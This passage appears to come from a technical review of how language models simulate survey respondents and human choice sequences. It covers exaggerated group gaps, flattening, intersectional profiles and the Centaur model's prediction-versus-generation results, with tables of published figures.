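The comparison with the lookup does give a useful warning, because the lookup is so simple. It correctly predicted 58.9% of individual answers on the US survey. No model beat that, and the logistic regression reached 62.2%. On the values survey, the lookup was right 38.8% of the time and the models between 17.0% and 27.7%. You can't tell from a log loss of 0.84 alone that a table of human answers would do better.

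### How much of the excess is noise

Some of the median excess may come from small samples. Chen and colleagues calculated eta-squared from the full surveys for people, but from only about 100 respondents per question for the models. Group averages in a small sample differ by chance, which raises eta-squared. If seven political groups had identical views, a sample of 100 single answers would still give an average eta-squared of 6/99, or about 0.06.

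A bias of 0.06 is as large as many of the reported medians. The paper gets its confidence intervals by resampling respondents, which doesn't remove this bias because every resample contains it. The bias could be much larger for countries, since about 91 respondents per question were spread across as many as 63 of them. Asking for probabilities should reduce the bias by removing the randomness of single answers. But a bias of 0.06 can't explain the result for banks or gender roles.

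A larger study, *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026), gives firmer evidence that exaggeration is common. It had two models answer 15 attitude questions as each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries. It then predicted the human and simulated answers from the same profiles and tested the predictions on people left out of the fitting. The profiles included personal values, so they should explain more than demographics alone.

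The table splits the variance of the answers into the part the profile explains and the rest, with the total human variance set to 1. The values for the unexplained part and the models' total variance are approximate and derived from the paper's other figures.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the profile | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Unexplained | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
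| Total variance | 1 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Share explained | 19% | 70% | 73% |

Both models exaggerated the differences between profiles and understated the differences among people with similar profiles. Gemini's total variance was close to the human value only because these errors partly cancelled. Repeating the same prompts didn't restore the missing variety, because the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the unexplained variation among people.

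### Choosing the wrong group

Companies use simulated respondents to decide which customers to target, so Chen and colleagues measured how the errors would affect that choice. For each question and trait, they calculated the share of each group that fell at the high end of the scale. They then compared the gap between the highest and lowest shares in the simulation with the same gap among real people.

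Sonnet's single answers typically made the gap 2.3 times too wide on the US survey and 2.5 times too wide on the values survey. Across all models and prompts, the median ratios ranged from 1.3 to 4.7, with most between 2 and 4. Sonnet also put the wrong group at the top in 50% of cases on the US survey and 72% on the values survey.

Some of the simulated divisions were small or absent among real respondents. The paper counts a split as spurious if the real gap is at most 10 percentage points and the model's is at least 25. On the values survey, this happened in 28% of cases for Sonnet and up to 41% for Haiku and Llama 70B. In one case, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should provide for everyone, while the model's groups differed by 74.

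Even a perfect simulation of this size would make some of these mistakes. Suppose seven groups of 14 people are drawn from populations in which exactly 20% hold a view. The highest and lowest groups in the sample will differ by about 28 points on average, enough to count as a spurious split. Or suppose 55% of one group and 50% of another hold a view. In samples of 50 people from each, the second group will come out ahead more than a quarter of the time.

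Comparing the error rates with those of equally small samples of real people would therefore make them easier to interpret. The 74-point gap is clear, with a 95% interval of 60 to 86 points.

Simulations can also get the direction of a difference right. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which simulated respondents anticipated which candidate survey questions would divide groups, and in which direction, for three of the four traits tested. That might be useful to a survey designer looking for divisive questions, but a company that needs the size of a market segment would still have to ask real people.

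### How opinions go together

People who hold one opinion are often more likely to hold another, but percentages for separate questions don't capture these links. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) notes that a researcher with only these percentages still has to decide how to combine them into respondents.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether models reproduce such links between groups. They simulated ten overlapping groups from the World Values Survey, such as women, Germans and conservatives, in two ways. One was to tell Phi-3-mini, a small language model, which group to answer for. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model fine-tuned on Reddit posts from forums for each group. The comparison has four steps:

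1. Calculate each group's average answer to each of 175 questions.
2. For every pair of questions, calculate the correlation between the two sets of ten group averages. If groups that value religion more also put more weight on obedience, for example, that correlation is positive.
3. Repeat this with the simulated groups.
4. Compare the two lists of 15,225 correlations, both by correlating them with each other and by calculating the root-mean-square error.

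| | Correlation with the human pattern | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Phi-3-mini with group prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Human averages, shuffled | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| One half of the human data against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 |

OpinionGPT matched the answers to single questions better for eight of the ten groups, but prompting reproduced the pattern of correlations slightly better. Scoring the questions one at a time would therefore have favored OpinionGPT despite its worse match to the correlations. Neither method came close to the human pattern. When the researchers averaged the questions into 12 topics, the correlation rose to 0.240 for prompting and fell to −0.018 for OpinionGPT. Phi-3-mini is much weaker than current models, so the results are better evidence of what single-question scores can miss than of what the best models can do.

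This test uses only group averages, so it also can't detect whether individual people combine their opinions realistically. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, prove that shuffling each question's answers among the members of a group leaves the score unchanged. They also drew every answer independently from the shares of human answers in each group, so that only group membership linked a simulated person's answers. The result scored 0.994, almost the same as real data.

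They propose comparing whole respondents instead. For each real person, they find the simulated person whose answers to 100 questions are closest on average. They then divide the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances between each real person and the nearest other real person. A score of 1 means that the simulation covers the population as well as another human sample would, and a higher score means that some people are further from their closest simulated counterpart.

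| Source of simulated people | World Values Survey, US | US election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model with pairwise correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's shares corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

The statistical methods had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they were tested on. But the correction also gave the language models the share of people who chose each answer to every question, and the language models still did worse than the statistical model with pairwise correlations. Some language models produced simulated respondents clustered around typical answers, while others, at least on the election survey, produced combinations of answers far from those of any real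 respondent.

Simulated answers can also be more closely related to one another than real people's answers are. Suchecki and Florès estimated that the 15 answers effectively had nearly ten independent dimensions for people but only about five for each model. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) summarises other studies in which simulated people answered too consistently or their answers correlated too strongly. A model that inferred most answers from the same few facts in the profile would be expected to produce this pattern.

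### Flattening and caricature

Other researchers say that language models flatten groups, making the members of each group sound too alike. The best-known study is by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*. For each of 16 identities, they collected 100 free-text answers per question from people with that identity and from four 2023 models told to adopt it. The models' answers were less varied than people's, as measured by how different the answers were from each other, how many distinct words and phrases they used and how many different positions they took.

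All of those measures apply within one group, so they don't conflict with eta-squared. If every simulated conservative gives the same very conservative answer and every simulated liberal gives the same very liberal one, there is no variation within either group and the difference between them is exaggerated.

Wang and colleagues also found signs of caricature, with some simulated identities sounding more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border, though few people would expect eyesight to matter so much to someone's views on immigration.

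The prompt seems to affect whether simulated answers vary too little within a group. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, asked eight models how 1,000 people with a given profile would answer questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The simulated answers within each group were more spread out than the real ones, by about 0.2 nats of entropy. One likely reason is that the models gave whole distributions instead of single answers.

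Most gaps between groups were still too wide. The table shows the average total variation distance between a group's answers and the whole population's, for people and for GPT-4o-mini.

| Trait | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.039 | 0.074 |
| Party | 0.071 | 0.130 |
| Race | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Religion | 0.088 | 0.093 |

Noise could explain part of the exaggeration for gender and party, because repeated runs of the same prompt differed by about 0.119. But if noise were the only cause, the gaps for race and religion should have widened too. Those were the only traits GPT-4o-mini didn't exaggerate, even though they divided real people most. So the model flattened racial and religious differences relative to party, even though it widened most gaps.

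A claim that a model flattens groups therefore needs to specify whether it concerns variety within a group, the distance between groups or the relative importance of different traits. Across these studies, the evidence that models exaggerate gaps between groups is fairly consistent, but the evidence on variety within groups is mixed. Whether models understate or overstate that variety may depend on how researchers ask for answers.

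### Small groups and overlapping identities

A simulator is hardest to check for the groups with the fewest survey respondents. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared the correlations in a simulated survey with those in human data and found a concordance of 0.86 for 812 independents and 0.40 for 215 conservatives. The 95% interval for conservatives ran from 0.00 to 0.65. The simulator clearly did worse for them than for independents, but its match to conservatives could be anywhere from nonexistent to moderately good.

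Combining traits makes groups even smaller. For this reason, Hu and colleagues described each group in SimBench by only one trait. Rennard and Xypolopoulos included every combination of up to three traits that had at least 20 respondents. They measured the noise by splitting each group in half and comparing the halves.

| Traits in the profile | Distance between human halves | GPT-4o-mini's distance from people |
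|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.269 |

After the researchers corrected for sampling noise in the human data, the models did no worse on unusual combinations of traits than on common ones. The models' error seems to grow as profiles become more specific, but the human data also gets noisier. Without the correction, unusual combinations such as Republican atheists looked hardest to simulate. The raw error for that group was 0.277, of which the researchers attribute 0.099 to sampling noise.

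They then tested whether models use both traits in a profile. Each trait has its own pattern of errors. For example, a model might give too much weight to one option when simulating Republicans and to a different option when simulating Black people. When it simulates Black Republicans, its errors should resemble the sum of the two patterns if it uses both traits, or only the pattern for the trait it uses if it ignores the other.

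For GPT-4o-mini, a single trait's pattern fitted better than the sum in 78.4% of cases. Because the test picks whichever single trait fits best, a single trait can win even when both count. In artificial cases, a single trait won 40.3% of the time when both traits counted and 84.3% of the time when only one did. GPT-4o-mini's result is therefore much closer to what using one trait would produce than to what using both would. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had similar raw figures, 79.1% and 77.8%, in a smaller test.

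The choice of which trait to keep was close to random. The models kept the trait that mattered more to real people's answers only 53% to 58% of the time, and they dropped race and religion too often. GPT-4o-mini tended to drop minority identities (Black, Hispanic, Asian, Jewish or atheist) and to keep the fact that someone was white.

The answers of real groups were easier to combine. Rennard and Xypolopoulos estimated the answers of people with two traits by adding the survey shares for each trait and subtracting the share for the whole population. If 60% of Republicans, 30% of Black respondents and 45% of everyone support a policy, the estimate for Black Republicans is 45%. This rule had an average error of 0.062, about a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because people with both traits also count towards the shares for each one. Applying the rule to the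 model's answers for single traits didn't help, since those answers were already too far from the human ones.

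## Centaur: predicting the next choice and generating a whole sequence

In many psychology experiments, people make dozens of choices in a row and learn from the results. A model can predict each choice from a person's real earlier choices, or it can generate the whole sequence itself. Predicting the next choice well doesn't guarantee generating a realistic sequence, just as a reward model's accuracy on fixed test pairs didn't guarantee that it would score a trained model's own answers well.

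In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the open language model Llama 3.1 70B on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts what a participant will do next in any experiment that researchers can describe in words.

Centaur's log loss for one choice is −ln q(choice | everything the person saw, chose and received before it). The average was 0.44 nats on people left out of training, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised cognitive models. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one experiment. If Centaur gets a person's tenth choice wrong, it still predicts the eleventh from the tenth choice the person really made, so its own mistakes never enter the history.

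### A model that repeats the last choice

Suppose a person chooses 100 times between two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swap after trial 50. The person plays the better machine from the start, notices the change and switches once, at trial 56. A model assigns a 99% probability to the person repeating their last choice, whatever the rewards.

This model's loss is 0.69 nats on the first choice, 0.01 on each of the 98 repeats, and 4.61 on the switch. Its average loss is 0.063 nats per choice, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Predicting the switch perfectly would lower the average by only 0.046 nats.

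When the model plays by itself, starting on a random machine, it switches about once per 100 trials on average, as the person did, but its switches are unrelated to reward. In 37% of runs it never switches. It wins half the time, the same as choosing at random, while the person wins 77% of the time on average.

In principle, a low enough excess loss would rule this out. If the same rules generate the rewards for humans and the model, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from human sequences to model sequences is the sum of the expected excess losses of the individual predictions. But this sum grows with the number of choices. An excess of 0.01 nats per choice adds up to 1 nat over 100 choices, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance only to 0.71 or less. Over 200 choices the limit reaches 1, which is the largest possible distance.

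### How a good predictor can underreact to reward

In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) measured this problem with artificial players whose rules were known. In one test, the players chose 200 times among four options with drifting rewards. Apart from some random choices, they used only what they had learned about the rewards. A fine-tuned Llama model predicted their choices with a loss of 0.392 nats, close to the 0.356 of the true rule. A version trained without seeing any rewards reached 0.475, compared with 1.386 for random guessing. Players tend to stay with options that have given high rewards, so their past choices probably carry much of the information in the rewards.

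Xie then replaced each player's past rewards with another player's and left the choices unchanged. The true rule's loss rose by 2.07 nats. The Llama model's rose by 0.19, less than a tenth as much, even though the model had come within 0.04 nats of the best possible loss. Xie didn't have the models play by themselves, but a weak response to reward should matter more when they do, because a model's own past choices don't contain a real player's knowledge of which choices earned high rewards.

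There is good evidence that Centaur-style models do more than continue a pattern of past choices. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained models smaller than Centaur on the same data, then removed parts of the prompts in 27 experiments. On their scale, 1 means no loss of accuracy and 0 means no better than guessing. Removing the instructions gave a score of 0.84. Removing most of the instructions and replacing the stimuli and feedback with placeholders such as "some points" gave −0.12. That score may be below guessing partly because the altered prompts were unfamiliar. The results don't show that the models respond to rewards as strongly as people do.

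### Three tasks, predicted and generated

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on both predicting the next choice and generating a whole sequence. They compared Centaur and a smaller version of it with Llama models of the same sizes and with specialised models. To generate a sequence, they sampled each choice from the model's probabilities and added the choice and its result to the prompt.

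| Task | Data for prediction | Generated runs | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 32 artificial runs | 32 | Rescorla–Wagner, repetition |
| Horizon task | 6 of 31 people | 31 | Rescorla–Wagner |
| Card sorting | 75 of 375 people | 75 | Sequential learning |

The Rescorla–Wagner model keeps a value V for each option. After a reward r, it changes the chosen option's value by α(r − V), where α is the learning rate. It picks higher-valued options more often. The repetition model works like the one in the example above.

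The reversal task also matched the example, with 100 trials and a swap after trial 50. Centaur predicted the choices better than Llama 70B, but the choices it generated shifted less after the swap. In some runs it stayed with the first option to the end, and in others it hovered between 40% and 60%. Llama's choices looked more like the data.

Those data came from simulations of a Rescorla–Wagner model with a single set of parameters. The result shows that one model can be better than another at predicting the next choice but worse at generating a whole sequence. It doesn't measure how far Centaur is from human behaviour, which varies more from person to person.

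The other two tasks used human data. In the horizon task, people make four instructed choices between two options and then either one or six free choices. When they have six free choices, they are more willing to try the option they know less about, since they can use what they learn. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as the Rescorla–Wagner model did. But when it generated its own choices, it showed neither this effect nor the increase in good choices that people show over the six trials.

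An evaluator could have found part of this failure without generating anything. In *S1CogBench*, Hou (2026) examined people's first free choice after they had seen one option more often than the other. People chose the less familiar option 10 percentage points more often when they had six free choices than when they had one. Given the same histories, eight models, including the small Centaur, predicted changes between −0.5 and 2.6 points. Yet the small Centaur's overall loss was 0.409 nats, close to the 0.400 of a fitted Rescorla–Wagner model. The human figure comes from only six people, but for every model the 95% interval for its gap from the human figure excluded zero.

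In the card-sorting task, people match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur wasn't trained on this task, and it did worse than the specialised model at both prediction and generation. The result is therefore evidence of poor generalisation rather than of a gap between Centaur's prediction and generation.

Hou's results for the small Centaur on the same task show how much depends on the way a researcher turns probabilities into choices:

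| | Correct | Repeats a wrong rule | Abandons a right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.0% | 7.3% | 1.9% |
| Sequential learning model | 48.9% | 9.5% | 4.6% |
| Random choice | 25.0% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Small Centaur, choices drawn at random from its probabilities | 27.1% | 16.9% | 16.8% |
| Small Centaur, always its most likely choice | 34.3% | 48.5% | 3.7% |

When the small Centaur sampled its choices from its predicted probabilities, its behavior was barely different from random choice. When it always took the most likely choice, it was more accurate and rarely switched away from a correct rule, but it kept using wrong rules far more than people did.

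### Evidence in Centaur's favour

Binz and colleagues had already fed Centaur's own choices back to it in three experiments, which they call a much stronger test than predicting the next choice. Their most persuasive result comes from the two-step task, in which a first choice leads to one of two places and a second choice there may bring a reward. Each first option leads to the same place 70% of the time.

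Suppose a rare transition ends in a reward. A "model-free" learner repeats the first choice because a reward followed it, while a "model-based" learner switches because the other first choice leads more often to where the reward was. Some people use one strategy almost exclusively, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated runs covered the same range. A model of the average participant would have produced the same mixture every time and so failed this test.

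They also report that Centaur earned about as much as people in the horizon task and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues measured something different, so their results do not necessarily conflict with these. A model could match people's average preference for the less familiar option without adjusting that preference to the number of choices remaining.

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes data generated by recent versions of Centaur as often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) partly supports that. It compared Centaur with people on card sorting, a gambling task with four decks of cards, and a task about buying information before deciding. On measures of how people made their choices, Centaur's averages differed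 from the human ones by 0.44 standard deviations, while those of three general-purpose models from 2025 differed by 1.07 to 1.65. A classifier labelled 44% of Centaur's runs as human, and at most 20% of the other models' runs.

Several features of the test probably helped Centaur. The classifier was trained on output from people and general-purpose models but not from Centaur, so it could not learn Centaur's particular errors. The main measure compares averages and can miss differences in spread. The tasks also lasted at most ten trials, which left little time for small errors to build up.

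### What a good fit says about the mind

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) accept that Centaur reproduced the human spread of strategies in the two-step task. They object to treating this as evidence that Centaur works as the mind does, since different mechanisms can produce the same choices. For example, Centaur's parameters don't change when it receives a reward, and it has nothing like the narrow limits of human working memory.

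This objection applies to Centaur as a theory of cognition but has less force against using it in place of participants. Namazova and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is useful even though it doesn't model how they fold.

Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that Centaur's fit is easy to match. Five general-purpose models, which could look up information about the two-step task, had losses of 0.54 to 0.58 nats, close to Centaur's published 0.51. But the information included the reward on the current trial. When they retested two of the models without it, the losses rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as guessing. They also estimated probabilities by repeating each request at temperature zero, where variation between replies is a poor measure of the model's real probabilities. The experiment therefore adds little to their argument, which doesn't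 depend on it.

### Theories built from simulated choices

Imperfect simulations can still be useful for some research. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for theories of how people choose between two products with several ratings each. In each of 25 rounds, language models designed experiments to distinguish between two competing theories, Centaur supplied the choices, and a language model replaced or revised the losing theory.

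They then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with people. The table gives the mean squared error in the predicted share of people choosing a product, and the square root of that error as a typical error.

| Theory | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Best theory found with Centaur | 0.021 | 14 points |
| Other theory found with Centaur | 0.034 | 18 points |
| Theories found with people | 0.018 | 13 points |
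| Take The Best (use only the most reliable rating that differs) | 0.110 | 33 points |
| Tallying (count which product wins on more ratings) | 0.161 | 40 points |

The theories found with people had an advantage because the search had used these same ten experiments. The two simple rules were easy to beat because both ignore the size of the differences between ratings. Even so, the theories found with Centaur clearly described more than Centaur's quirks.

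Jagadish and colleagues argue that the simulator only had to reproduce the patterns that distinguished the competing theories. The task also avoided Centaur's known weaknesses, since each choice was independent, nobody received feedback, and the training data included a similar task. The result is compatible with Centaur's failure to adapt after a reversal. It comes from a single run of the search. The researchers recommend switching to human participants when the theories make similar predictions or the experiments move away from the training data.

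### Choosing what to compare

A test of generated sequences should compare the behaviour that the experiment was designed to reveal:

| Task | Statistics to compare |
|---|---|
| Reversal learning | Share choosing each option on each trial around the swap; trials needed to switch; share of runs that never switch |
| Horizon task | Change in choosing the less familiar option when more choices remain; share of good choices on each free trial |
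| Card sorting | Accuracy, repeated wrong rules and abandoned right rules |
| Two-step task | How often the first choice is repeated after each combination of reward and common or rare transition; spread of strategies |
| Four-deck gambling | Staying after wins, leaving after losses, improvement over time and variety of decks |
| Independent product choices | Share choosing each product in every pair |

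No single list works for every task, because the same behaviour can mean different things from one to another. Repeating a choice after a loss is often sensible with a slot machine that pays 80% of the time, but repeating a rule after negative feedback in card sorting is always an error. The total number of switches is a poor test of reversal learning, since the repetition model matches it on average.

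Researchers should compare the spread of these statistics across runs as well as their averages. If half the runs switch completely after a reversal and half never do, the average choice is 50/50, the same as if every run chose at random. A split-half comparison of the human data, as in the survey tests, would show how much difference to expect from chance.

Keeping some statistics out of training also helps. Rmus and colleagues trained models to match particular measures of human behaviour, and the classifier labelled 66% of their runs as human. When the classifier used measures the models hadn't trained on, the share fell to 39%. For Centaur, which hadn't trained directly on any of these measures, the figures were 44% and 43%.
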